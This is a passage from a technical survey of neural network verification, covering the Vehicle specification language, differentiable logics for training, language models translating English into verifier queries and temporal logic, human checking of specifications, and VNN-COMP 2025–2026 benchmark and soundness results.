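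The main restriction is that variables must appear linearly. Vehicle rejects conditions such as x · x > 2, so it also rejects the energy property of Qin and colleagues' pendulum. It also cannot verify properties that alternate between "for all" and "there exists", such as "for every output y there is an input x with f(x) = y". In both cases, the type-checker identifies the part of the specification that causes the problem. The writer must then find a linear approximation or a different property, as Afzal and colleagues did for confidence.

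Vehicle can write queries in VNN-LIB format, but Marabou is the only verifier it runs directly. A user who needs another verifier has to run the queries separately and combine the answers. Vehicle also doesn't check whether the verifier supports the network's layers.

### Passing the result to a theorem prover

A property of the network is often only one step in a proof about a whole system. For the car in a crosswind, a verifier checks the limit on the controller's output, and a theorem prover then shows that the car never leaves the road. Teuber and colleagues had earlier divided a safety proof in a similar way, but they had to join the two halves on paper. If the property had differed between the halves by a sign or a constant, no program would have detected the mismatch.

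In Daggitt and colleagues' car example, Vehicle uses one specification to train the controller, send queries to Marabou, and write a file for the theorem prover. The file declares the controller as a function with hidden contents and states the verified property as an axiom, so the prover can use the property without loading the network. Earlier attempts to represent trained networks inside provers scaled badly and supported only three operators, while PyTorch, a common training library, has about 3,500.

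Vehicle originally exported only to Agda, and Daggitt and colleagues added Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Supporting each prover took fewer than 1,000 lines of code in the compiler, compared with about 60,000 for Vehicle's links to training and verification tools.

Part of the new work is telling Booleans, which a program can compute, from propositions, which someone has to prove. Agda and Rocq separate the two, but machine-learning engineers rarely meet the distinction. A test such as x ≤ 0 inside an "if" has to be a Boolean, while a statement about every input of the network has to be a proposition, because the prover cannot run the verifier. Vehicle's type-checker works out which is which, so the writer can use the same "not" and "and" for both.

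The resulting proof depends on more software than an ordinary one. If Marabou or Vehicle's compiler has a bug, the prover may accept a false axiom. Daggitt and colleagues consider a mismatch between Vehicle and the provers unlikely because Vehicle's language is small.

A more ordinary danger is that someone retrains the network after verification, and the old proof may no longer hold for it. In Agda and Rocq, the prover calls Vehicle to compare the network file with a stored fingerprint of the verified network, and the proof fails if they don't match. Isabelle/HOL and Imandra do not have this check yet, so engineers have to keep track of changes to the network themselves.

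Choosing a prover also takes expertise. Agda's standard library has no real numbers, so Vehicle exports them as fractions, which is valid only if the network avoids functions such as tanh. For the medical device, Daggitt and colleagues needed Rocq's libraries for derivatives and exponentials, and the proof took about 1,200 lines. Vehicle copies the limits in the car's property into the prover without error, but it does not help find them.

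### Training a network from the same specification

A network trained only on labelled examples often violates the property, so engineers also train for it directly. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss, so someone has to turn the property into a number. A differentiable logic does this systematically by replacing comparisons and the connectives "and" and "or" with arithmetic. Vehicle can generate the loss from the same specification it uses for verification, which removes a source of error. Cordeiro and colleagues report that even for simple robustness, the property people trained for has differed from the one they verified.

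In DL2, a differentiable logic that Fischer and colleagues published in 2019, the loss for "a is at most b" is max(a − b, 0), and "and" adds the losses. In the three-class network, class 2 and class 3 should both score at most as high as class 1. At the input (0.5, 0.2), the scores are 0.2, 0.3 and −0.3, so the loss is 0.1 + 0 = 0.1. During training, the computer searches the box around each seed for the input with the highest loss, then changes the weights to reduce a combined total:

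> prediction loss + λ · (highest property loss found in the box)

The constant λ determines how much the property counts compared with accuracy.

A low loss does not mean that the property holds, because even a loss of 0.001 is a violation that a verifier would report. A loss of zero may only mean that the search missed the violation. At ε = 0.3, for example, the loss is zero at (0.5, 0.26) but positive at (0.5, 0.2). Starting the search at the seed does not help, because the loss is zero everywhere near it and the search has no slope to follow.

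DL2's loss is provably zero exactly when the network satisfies the property. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) object in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* that this result is of little use, because the loss is never exactly zero in practice. The theorem gives no meaning to the values that training produces, and no reason why reducing them should help.

The choice of arithmetic for "and" is also harder than it looks. Ideally, improving either requirement should reduce the loss (this is called shadow-lifting), repeating a requirement should change nothing, and grouping should not matter. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) cites a proof by Varnai and Dimarogonas that no operation can do all of this. Three simple candidates each fail in a different way:

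| Loss for "a and b" | Improving either one helps | Repetition changes nothing | Grouping does not matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | no | yes | yes |
| a + b | yes | no | yes |
| (a + b)/2 | yes | yes | no |

Capucci and colleagues propose a family of logics called quantitative linear logic, in which the loss for "a is at most b" is simply a − b and can be negative. For "and", they use a smooth version of the maximum:

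> (1/p) · ln(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

The number p sets how closely the formula follows the true maximum. Coming closer to meeting either requirement always lowers the loss, and the way requirements are grouped does not change the result. Stating the same requirement twice adds (ln 2)/p to the loss, which is 0.69 for p = 1 but only 0.07 for p = 10. The paper's code listing is the better source for implementing the logic, because one of the paper's displayed equations swaps "and" with "or".

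Their main result, called adequacy, gives every value of the loss a logical meaning. In this logic, a statement has a degree of provability between zero and infinity instead of being simply provable or not. Capucci and colleagues prove that, at any single input, this degree equals e^(−loss), taking the network's outputs there as given. Reducing the loss therefore always increases the degree to which the network satisfies the property at that input. For the three-class network, the formulas give:

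| p | Seed (0.5, 0.5): loss | Degree | Input (0.5, 0.2): loss | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 10 | −0.43 | 1.54 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| infinite | −0.50 | 1.65 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With infinite p, a degree of at least 1 means that every comparison holds, so the seed passes and the other input fails. With p = 1, even the seed's degree is below 1, although every comparison holds for it. A user who trains with a small p therefore cannot tell from the loss whether every comparison holds, but can check afterwards by recomputing the loss with infinite p.

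The theorem covers one input at a time. It does not extend to "for all x in the box" because the logic so far handles only finite lists of conditions. Capucci and colleagues leave quantifiers over continuous inputs to future work. Training still requires a search for the worst input, and a verifier still has to check the result.

Experiments are needed to show whether a better logic leads to more proofs. Capucci and colleagues cite a study that found that a low loss did not reliably lead to good verification results with any of the most popular differentiable logics. Flinkow (2026) reports in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* that with the new logic, a network's resistance to adversarial attacks correlates well with what off-the-shelf verifiers can then prove. Capucci and colleagues call this evaluation independent, but Flinkow's abstract presents the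 logic as the paper's own proposal.

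## Can language models write the specification, and how would anyone check it?

Vehicle shortens a specification to a few lines, but someone still has to write those lines in a formal language. A language model could write them from an ordinary sentence. Checking the result is harder, because only the person who wrote the sentence knows what they meant, and they may not be able to read the formula.

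Research on translating English into specifications mostly targets ordinary programs or temporal logic, which describes how a system behaves over time. *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that translates English into queries for neural network verifiers, and calls it the first framework of its kind. Nobody seems to have published a test of a language model writing VNN-LIB or Vehicle directly.

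### From a sentence to a query

Their main example is "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." No fixed set of pixels expresses this, because the beak is in a different place in every photograph. The system therefore writes a separate query for each photograph:

1. A language model reads the sentence and returns an object, "bird beak", and an operation, "occlude".
2. Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts descriptions in words, draws a box around the beak.
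3. The user approves the box. If the user rejects it, the system stops and returns "unknown".
4. A program writes constraints that let the pixels inside the box change and keep all others fixed.
5. An ordinary verifier checks the query.

Let N be the classifier, x the photograph, and B(x, box) the set of versions of x in which the box is masked. The property is then:

> for all x′ in B(x, box), N(x′) = N(x)

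Unlike Xie and colleagues' specification networks, the detector runs before verification starts, so the verifier does not have to process a second network. This also means that each proof covers only one photograph.

The word "occlude" appears in the worked example but not in the published instructions for the language model, which require it to choose one of nine actions: remove the object, add noise to it, rotate it, or raise or lower its brightness, contrast or size. The model therefore has to pick the action closest to "occlude". If "remove" means painting the box black, the set of images to check contains only one, and running the network on it is enough, without a verifier. If every pixel in the box may take any value, the set covers any leaf or twig that could fill the box, and the property is much harder to prove.

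Elboher and colleagues tested the translation on a classifier for 200 bird species and a network that rates credit risk. They used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since surpassed. Across both datasets, the two language models correctly identified the object or feature in 85% to 98% of cases and the action in 95% to 100%.

Detection was the weak step. In the two best settings, the detector found the right region for 55% of the bird queries, and stricter thresholds lowered this to 38% and 23%. The paper's 83% figure is the share of queries for which at least one of the four settings worked. To reach that rate in practice, someone would have to look at all four results and pick the right one.

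The researchers judged every output by hand. They do not report how many sentences they tested or how many proofs and counterexamples they obtained, although all their percentages are consistent with a set of 40 sentences. They describe an audio version, for requirements such as detecting a siren over drilling noise, but did not build its detector. They ran no user study because they considered it too costly. The experiments show that the parts can be connected, but not that someone without training would end up with the right query.

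### What does the proof cover?

Elboher and colleagues conclude that their interface gives users access to verifiers "without sacrificing soundness or completeness". Those guarantees apply to the generated query, so the user can still get a wrong answer if the interface mistranslates the request.

In the earlier three-class network, with the seed (0.8, 0.3), suppose the second pixel shows the beak and the user asks whether noise of up to 0.1 on the beak can change the label. It can, because class 2 wins at (0.8, 0.2). If the detector marks the first pixel instead, the verifier proves that the label never changes, since class 1 leads class 2 by 0.1 for every value of that pixel from 0.7 to 0.9. This proof is correct, but it doesn't cover noise on the beak.

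Users should catch a misplaced box at the approval step, because it is easy to see. In the published algorithm, however, they approve only the box, before the program writes the query, and not the action. A user who asked about a missing beak would not find out that the language model had chosen "add noise". Approval also takes time, since someone with 100 photographs would have to look at 100 boxes and would reject about 45 of them at the best single setting.

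Even a well-placed box usually includes some feathers and background, because it is a rectangle. A counterexample may depend on those pixels instead of the beak. Elboher and colleagues plan to replace boxes with exact outlines.

The formula also omits the word "correctly", since it requires the masked photograph to get the same label as the original, whether or not that label is right. The bird classifier has an accuracy of 74.58%, so for about a quarter of photographs a proof would show only that the wrong label stays the same. The writer can fix this by comparing N(x′) with the true label, if someone has supplied one.

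### One sentence, two properties

Some sentences have no single correct translation. Elboher and colleagues' example for tabular data is "The credit decision should not change for applicants younger than 50." They call the translation straightforward and suggest the constraint x₃′ ≤ 50, where x₃ is the applicant's age, together with a condition that the output stays the same. (This includes applicants who are exactly 50, whom the sentence excludes.)

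The sentence does not state what may vary while the decision stays the same. Let x be an applicant younger than 50. One reading varies only the age:

> for all x′, if x′₃ < 50 and x′ equals x in every other feature, then class(f(x′)) = class(f(x))

Another keeps the age fixed and lets the other details change slightly:

> for all x′, if x′₃ = x₃ and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then class(f(x′)) = class(f(x))

Under the first reading, the bank must not treat a 25-year-old differently from a 45-year-old with the same finances. The second reading requires local robustness, but only for younger applicants. A network that approves everyone aged 30 or over and refuses everyone else violates the first property and satisfies the second. A network that ignores age and approves anyone who earns at least 30,000 satisfies the first property. But if ε allows income to change by 100, it violates the second for a younger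 applicant who earns 30,050, because the change can take them below the threshold.

The published instructions for the credit data let the language model return only the name of a feature and one of three actions ("increase", "decrease" or "change"). Its answer here would presumably be "age" and "change", which leaves out the number 50. Near-perfect accuracy on this dataset therefore means that the model nearly always named the right feature and action, which is less than a full specification.

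Ambiguity is also common in sentences about time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds a few operators to ordinary logic, including G ("at every step from now on"), F ("now or at some later step") and X ("at the next step"). Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *nl2spec*, asked five experts for sentences that a language model would find hard to translate into LTL. At least nine of the 36 sentences were ambiguous. One of them was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The expert meant the first formula below, and the tool produced the second:

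> G (a → (b or X b))
>
> G (a → X X b)

The first requires b now or at the next step, and the second requires b exactly two steps later. Many readers would probably expect a third meaning, that b holds at both of the next two steps.

The nl2spec tool makes such choices visible by pairing each phrase with its piece of the formula. The user can correct a piece, and the model then translates the sentence again. These corrections raised the number of correct translations from 16 of 36 (44%) to 31 (86%), with at most three rounds per sentence. But the researchers made the corrections themselves and knew the intended formulas, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary user would notice that a correction was needed.

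### How accurate are newer models?

nl2spec used models from 2022. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a harder benchmark. They generated 897 distinct LTL formulas, turned them into stiff English by fixed rules, and had language models paraphrase the results. Claude Opus 4.7 recovered an equivalent formula in 68% to 69% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in 63% to 67%. Reported accuracy on an earlier benchmark, built from only 43 formula templates, was 95% to 100%. On the new benchmark, accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, but depended much less on the length of the English sentence.

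When Bayat and colleagues turned the formulas into commands for a simulated robot, such as reaching the blue region, Opus 4.7 translated 48% of the commands correctly. The later steps were much more reliable. The software built a controller for 97% of the correct translations it supported, and all of those controllers satisfied their formulas.

Even the benchmark had translation errors. The researchers inspected the paraphrases that every tested model had failed on and rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases. The rewrites raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points.

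These scores may not carry over to network queries. *ReasonSTL* (2026) points out that most such work represents facts as symbols and does not have to deal with real-valued signals, physical units, thresholds or normalisation. These details caused most of the ACAS Xu mistakes described earlier.

Language models can also do poorly in less common formal languages. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on TLA+, a language for describing systems with many interacting parts. With the prompting strategy that did best on syntax, 26.6% of the outputs were syntactically valid. Only one of the four strategies produced any specifications that passed the model checker, at a rate of 8.6%. These averages include weak models, and the best model wrote valid syntax 92.3% of the time. VNN-LIB is much simpler than TLA+, but version 2.0 is only a year old, so models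 have had few examples to learn from.

Syntax is the easier problem. The formal grammar and typing rules that Roy and colleagues wrote for VNN-LIB 2.0 allow a program to reject a malformed query immediately. A translator can also avoid producing malformed output. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, use a small classifier that answers multiple-choice questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which place it is. A fixed program then assembles the answers into a formula. Every output is well-formed, but Schön and colleagues note that its accuracy can only be estimated. Such a translator can be right only if it can produce the intended formula, a limit that also applies to Elboher and colleagues' nine actions.

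In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7% of the translations were valid LTL, and 86.2% also passed checks that some behaviour satisfies the formula and some behaviour violates it. Only 27.8% had the intended meaning, so about two in three of the formulas that passed every automatic check were wrong.

### Can people tell when a specification is wrong?

Someone therefore has to compare the formula with the intention. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. Several experiments have measured how well people make this comparison, but none used queries for neural networks.

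Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with numerical signals and time limits. Each person saw 30 combinations of a starting position and a specification, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could meet it, or that it allowed plans that lose.

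On average, participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to give that answer, so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan instead of considering every plan.

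Indented English text and decision trees did not significantly improve on raw formulas. The 13 participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but their confidence was equally high whether they were right or wrong. In a follow-up, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) found an average accuracy of 65%. Active learning, a standard teaching method, made no significant difference, with or without feedback.

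Letting a model write and a person read still has something to recommend it, because reading is easier than writing. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, asked students and researchers to translate short LTL formulas into English and English sentences into LTL:

| Participants | Wrong when reading LTL | Wrong when writing LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
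| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common writing error was leaving out G. For example, "every request eventually gets an answer" is G (request → F answer). Without the G, the formula covers only a request at the first step, and a system that ignored all later requests would satisfy it. Some answers were wrong only because the English was unclear. Greenman and colleagues meant "Blue will turn on" to include a light that is already on, while some participants required it to be off first.

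Explaining a formula in one's own words is also easier than finding a fault in it. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers a working function and a postcondition written by a language model. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct postconditions and 49% of the incorrect ones, the latter about chance. They reported similar confidence in both cases, around 4 out of 5.

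In one of the paper's examples, a function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The model's postcondition compares all pairs "if i != j", apparently to avoid comparing a number with itself. But i and j are the values, not their positions in the list, so the postcondition also ignores pairs of equal numbers, even though the distance between them is zero.

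Explanations in English gave no overall benefit. With poor explanations, the programmers were less accurate than with good ones and more confident than with none. For the same reason, favourable opinions are weak evidence that a specification is correct. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 students trained in a specification language rated model-written specifications about as highly as the reference versions, but they did not have to find errors in them.

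### Testing a specification on examples

Zheng and colleagues want every generated specification to be checked for valid syntax and types, satisfiability, a link to a stated requirement, and agreement with how the system behaves. Programs can do much of this by running the specification on examples with known answers, so people have to judge examples instead of formulas.

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) checked specifications for 581 programming problems. A specification had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Suppose the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. A precondition that requires every item to be larger than the one before would wrongly reject lists with repeated numbers. A postcondition that accepts any position where the number occurs would let a verifier certify a program that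 returns the last such position.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed all the tests for 77.8% of the problems. The true rate may be lower, because measured success fell as the researchers added tests. A second language model used as the judge was less reliable, missing 26% of the failures the tests caught. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) notes that voting among several generated specifications can also pick a wrong one, because language models tend to make the same mistakes, even across different models. It proposes having models write the specification in two formal languages and comparing the results.

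The same approach works for a network query. For property 3 of ACAS Xu, three tests are cheap:

- Remove the output constraints and ask the solver for any input. If it finds none, the precondition is empty and the property is true of every network.
- Verify a fake network with constant outputs that always advises "clear of conflict". The verifier should refute the property.
- Take an encounter that the property should not cover, such as an intruder 15 degrees to one side with all other values in range, and check that the precondition excludes it.

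Applied to three of the mistakes described earlier, they give these results:

| Query | Precondition has a solution | Fake network | Intruder at 15 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | refuted | excluded |
| Score comparisons reversed | yes | **proved** | excluded |
| Heading left at 3.10 radians | **no** | **proved** | excluded |
| Direction left at ±0.06 radians | yes | refuted | **included** |

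Each result in bold reveals a mistake, but no single test finds all three mistakes. A second fake network that always advises a strong turn should pass, and if it fails, the postcondition is too strict. For image properties, such tests need labelled photographs, and they show only that the specification handles those photographs correctly.

It also helps to inspect real counterexamples after converting them back to feet and degrees. An engineer who sees an intruder 20 degrees to one side will notice that it is not "directly ahead". But if the specification is too weak, the verifier returns a proof instead of a counterexample, so the engineer has nothing to inspect and no reason to recheck the specification.

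Translating the specification back into words works in both cases. Bayat and colleagues do this with fixed rules, so that "always" appears in the English only if G appears in the formula. A language model adds an explanation, but the user approves only the rule-based sentence. This is sensible because a model that has seen the original request could describe what the user wanted instead of what the formula requires. For ACAS Xu, the rules would also have to reverse the normalisation. The unconverted bound of 0.06 would then read "within 21.6 degrees of straight ahead", which an engineer can recognise as wrong without reading the query.

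Bayat and colleagues have not yet measured how often users catch errors this way, and the poor results for English text in Siu and colleagues' experiment are a reason for caution. Siu and colleagues suggest two alternatives but have not tested them. A program could show users several specifications and ask which one is valid, or show them examples of the behaviour that a specification allows. For the credit rule, it could show the user two applicants with identical finances, a 35-year-old whom the network approves and a 25-year-old whom it refuses, and ask whether this breaks the rule. If the user answers yes, the second reading does not cover the whole requirement.

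## Is writing the property the real bottleneck?

Several people who build verification tools think stating properties is a bigger bottleneck than proving them. Albarghouthi argues this in his textbook. Cordeiro and ten co-authors make a related point in the title of their paper, which calls neural network verification a programming language challenge. The CAISAR team built a platform that handles much of the encoding.

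These are expert judgements, and they overlap, since at least two of the eleven co-authors work at CEA-List, which develops CAISAR. Some of the eleven design specification languages, which gives them a reason to stress the problem, but others develop verifiers such as Marabou, NNV and PyRAT. Neither Katz and colleagues' paper nor EASA's summary gives a count of hours, errors or abandoned projects, which would be direct evidence. The annual competition offers indirect evidence, because its reports describe what people verify, how they alter networks to make that possible, and where the tools fail.

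### What people verify

The 2025 competition had 25 benchmarks. Sixteen were in the regular track, which required votes from at least half of the participants, and nine were in the extended track. Each benchmark is a set of instances, and an instance consists of a network, a query and a time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the properties for 22 of the benchmarks. Sorted by kind of property, the 25 are:

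| Kind of property | Benchmarks | Instances | Tools with results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label in a box around an image | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, CORA, ViT, VGG-16, Traffic Signs | 843 | 1 to 6 |
| Same label on another set of inputs | MetaRoom, safeNLP, Dist Shift | 1,252 | 5 to 7 |
| Box around an image, other output condition | YOLO | 72 | 4 |
| Requirement from an application | ACAS Xu, cersyve, LSNC-ReLU, LinearizeNN, cGAN, NN4Sys, ml4acopf, Collins RUL | 684 | 1 to 7 |
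| Made to test or compare verifiers | SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench, TLL Verify Bench, ReluSplitter | 402 | 3 to 7 |
| Not described | MalBeWare, CCTSDB, Collins Aerospace | 195 | 2 to 6 |

Only six benchmarks test ordinary local robustness. Twelve others verify a different kind of property of a network with a practical task. These twelve contain 58% of the instances, or 39% without safeNLP, which has 1,080 instances. The distinction between the two groups is not exact, because some Collins RUL properties are robustness around a data point. Researchers also chose which benchmarks to submit, so the benchmarks may not reflect what companies need.

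The application requirements vary widely. NN4Sys checks that the error of networks that predict where a database stores a record stays within a limit. The ml4acopf benchmark checks that the settings a network chooses for a power grid do not break the limits on voltage and line load by too much. The cersyve benchmark covers every state of a control system, while most other benchmarks cover a small region.

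Non-standard properties did not reduce participation. On average, 5.5 of the seven tools have results on each of the twelve benchmarks with non-standard properties, compared with 4.0 on each of the six local robustness benchmarks. αβ-CROWN, the winner, solved 99% of the non-standard instances and 76% of the local robustness instances.

That comparison favors the non-standard properties. Ten of the twelve benchmarks have at most 800 inputs, while most of the image classifiers have thousands. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT, the proposers also removed images that a basic method could already verify. Some of the non-standard input sets are also tiny. MetaRoom's camera movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, and the query gives each pixel its own bounds instead of tracking the movement.

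The descriptions also show how much work went into fitting a property to the tools. LinearizeNN requires a controller's output to stay close to a linear function of its input. Its proposers added a connection that copies the input to the output, then a layer that computes the linear function, because of what they call the VNN-LIB limitation. The ml4acopf proposers moved the power-flow equations into the network because VNN-LIB has no sines or cosines. Four more of the twelve (cGAN, Dist Shift, cersyve and LSNC-ReLU) combine the network with a generator, a discriminator or a model of the controlled system.

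Two groups of proposers therefore blame the query format for a change to their network, while at least four blame the verifiers. Because image transformers are hard to verify, the ViT proposers made theirs shallow and narrow and replaced one type of layer. The YOLO proposers replaced most of an object detector with a much smaller network. The original database index in NN4Sys was a tree of networks, in which the first network's prediction selects the next one. Verifiers could not easily handle that selection, so the proposers trained one larger network instead. The TLL proposers rearranged their networks because many tools accept only fully connected ones. These four groups would still have had to change their networks if they had had a better specification language.

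### The first competition with VNN-LIB 2.0

The 2026 competition, held in Lisbon in July, was the first to use the new format. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, 24 of them in the regular track. αβ-CROWN won both tracks, its sixth win in a row.

All 24 regular benchmarks came in both versions of the format, and tools used version 1.0 when they did not support a construct in version 2.0. For the 25 benchmarks kept from 2025, the new files mostly restate old properties. The five new benchmarks are more informative. One is plain local robustness, and the other four exist only in version 2.0, which fits the claim that the old format was keeping properties out. But two of the four appear from their names to reuse the ACAS Xu networks of 2017, so someone may have built them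 to test the format rather than to answer an engineer's question.

The ACAS Xu benchmarks also let us compare different properties on roughly the same networks. All 13 tools have results on the original ten properties, but only five have results on monotonicity and only four on the comparison of similar networks. Some of this drop may be because fewer tools enter the extended track. The verifiers that could read the new queries did well, and αβ-CROWN solved all 200 instances of the four new benchmarks.

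On the monotonicity benchmark, the verifier refuted all 50 instances. Ladner and colleagues do not explain why these networks should be monotonic, so a reader cannot tell whether the networks are faulty or the property is unnecessary. An easier format helps people write a property, but they still need a reason to require it of a network.

Learning the format does not seem to take long. According to VNN-COMP's *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, the organizers held a half-day lab in Singapore in January 2026 and gave half an hour to proposing a benchmark, including creating the ONNX file, writing the VNN-LIB property and submitting both. Such sessions could remove much of the difficulty with syntax, but they cannot teach someone which bearing temperatures matter or how close two aircraft may come.

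### Would easier specification remove the other obstacles?

**Size.** GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,300 times as many as VGG-16, the largest network in the competition. Even the VGG-16 result is more limited than its parameter count suggests, because some of the 18 queries let only one pixel change. Making properties easier to write would not help verifiers handle larger networks. It might even increase their workload, since richer specifications often include extra networks that the verifier must also handle.

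Local robustness is the easiest property to write, but it is already hard to verify. For one new benchmark in 2026, the proposers trained six image classifiers to be provably robust and ran αβ-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994 queries (5%), and on 14% of those for the worst network. The proposers, who are also experts, conclude that verification "is becoming a major computational bottleneck" for such training, which suggests that writing the property is not the real bottleneck.

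**Networks that fail.** Their figures also show how often the network itself is the problem. For three of the six networks, the percentages of test images are:

| Dataset and ε | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Timed out | Correct but not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 (wide network) | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 | 10.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 | 20.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2 | 27.8 | 2.4 | 11.0 |

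The last column is the correct classifications minus the proofs and timeouts. On the second network, a verifier with unlimited time could prove at most 1.3 points more. The other 20 points are images with counterexamples. A specification language can help with these images only indirectly, by turning the property into a training loss, as Vehicle does.

A failure can also be due to the specification. In 2026, αβ-CROWN refuted 662 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances, although the proposers had trained the networks on the same regions. Each region is one of the paraphrase boxes described earlier, so the refutations alone don't show how many of the 662 involve text a person could type. Making the current specification easier to write would not change these results, though a better description of the inputs might.

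In Afzal and colleagues' experiments, requirements on class ranking timed out more than twice as often as local robustness on the same networks and regions. This comparison is better evidence than the competition's success rates, which mix different networks. People who can write these richer properties more easily will therefore run into the verifier's limits more often.

Choosing and configuring a verifier is a skill separate from writing the property, and a specification language does little to replace it. αβ-CROWN timed out on 11 of 18 VGG-16 queries in Afzal and colleagues' experiments, but in the 2026 competition, with settings chosen by its developers, it proved all 18. Different images, time limits and hardware may explain part of this. Kaulen entered a minimal tool, SuperSimple, partly to show what people without specialist knowledge can expect. It searches for a counterexample,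 computes bounds and stops, without splitting into cases. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 46%, compared with 94% for αβ-CROWN, though some of that gap comes from αβ-CROWN's better algorithms.

### When a proof is wrong

Jia and Rinard exploited rounding errors to find counterexamples to proved properties. These errors also complicate the competition's scoring, because an input that violates a property on one machine may satisfy it on another.

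In 2025, the organizers published two sets of results. For the first, they accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly on their own machine. For the second, they allowed an error of 0.000001. On CIFAR-100, NNV has 190 proofs in the first set and αβ-CROWN has 29 counterexamples. The benchmark has only 200 instances, so at least 19 had both a proof and a counterexample. In the second set, 19 of NNV's proofs count as errors, and NNV drops from first place on that benchmark to last. Rounding may not be the cause, because NNV also uses a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

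In 2025, every SoundnessBench instance contained a deliberately hidden counterexample, so any proof was wrong. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18. Both tools earned points for these proofs under the exact scoring but were penalized under the tolerant scoring.

The 2026 rules are stricter about inputs, which must satisfy the query exactly. If the output misses the violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Two tools can therefore still get credit for contradictory verdicts. On the 50 instances of the new cruise-control benchmark, αβ-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs and PyRAT for 17 counterexamples, so at least one instance was credited both ways.

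Some false proofs may go unnoticed. In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 ViT instances, while αβ-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better on these networks, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The ViT benchmark's proposers warn that it may fail to expose unsound verifiers because they removed images with known counterexamples.

Better specification helps with rounding more than with size. The number types in VNN-LIB 2.0 still do not identify one function, because the result can depend on the hardware and the order of operations. The organizers had to specify one version of the software that runs the network, and even then they call their rule a compromise. A writer can also build a margin into the property. If rounding changes each score by at most 0.0001, requiring the winning class to lead by more than 0.0002 ensures that rounding cannot change the label. This works only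 if someone can establish that limit on the rounding error, and it does not protect against a bug in the verifier.

### What happens when proofs become cheap?

Faster proofs make specification a larger share of the work even if it gets no harder. Suppose a project spends ten weeks stating properties and 90 proving them. If proving drops to three weeks, specification rises from 10% of the work to 77%. Specification is then the bottleneck in the sense that further savings must come mostly from it, although the project takes 13 weeks instead of 100.

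Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used the AI coding tool Claude Code to build a competitive neural network verifier, Vibecheck, in two months. It came second in both tracks of the 2026 competition. It solved 3,108 regular instances to αβ-CROWN's 3,164 and gave no incorrect answers. Vibecheck mostly uses known techniques, so it is not evidence that AI can remove the exponential growth in cases. But it does suggest that building a competitive verifier, or adding support for a new kind of constraint, no longer takes a team several years. Afzal and colleagues' objection that extending αβ-CROWN requires a deep understanding of its code may therefore matter less now.

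People who verify ordinary software also have to state properties, and the comparison with neural networks works best for generic properties. SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers, has a category for memory safety, which forbids a program to read or write memory it should not access. One can require this without knowing what the program is for. Local robustness is a similarly generic property for neural networks, and a script can write it for any classifier. But a violation of memory safety is nearly always a bug, while a change of label within ε may be correct if ε is large enough to turn one digit into another. Memory safety also covers a program's inputs in general, while local robustness covers only inputs near chosen examples.

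The comparison is weaker for properties that describe a task. A programmer can define what it means to sort a list, and the code's structure reflects that purpose, so a proof can follow it step by step. The programmer can also rewrite the code to make the proof easier. Training does not arrange a network's weights for people to read, and changing them means training again. Most networks also exist because nobody could define the task, and making the proof easier does not help anyone define it.

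Software verification and neural network verification also differ in what people can trust. A proof assistant can check a software proof no matter who or what wrote it. The neural network verification competition accepts a verifier's claim of a proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring verifiers to produce checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. Until then, AI-written verifiers will make answers easier to get but no easier to check.

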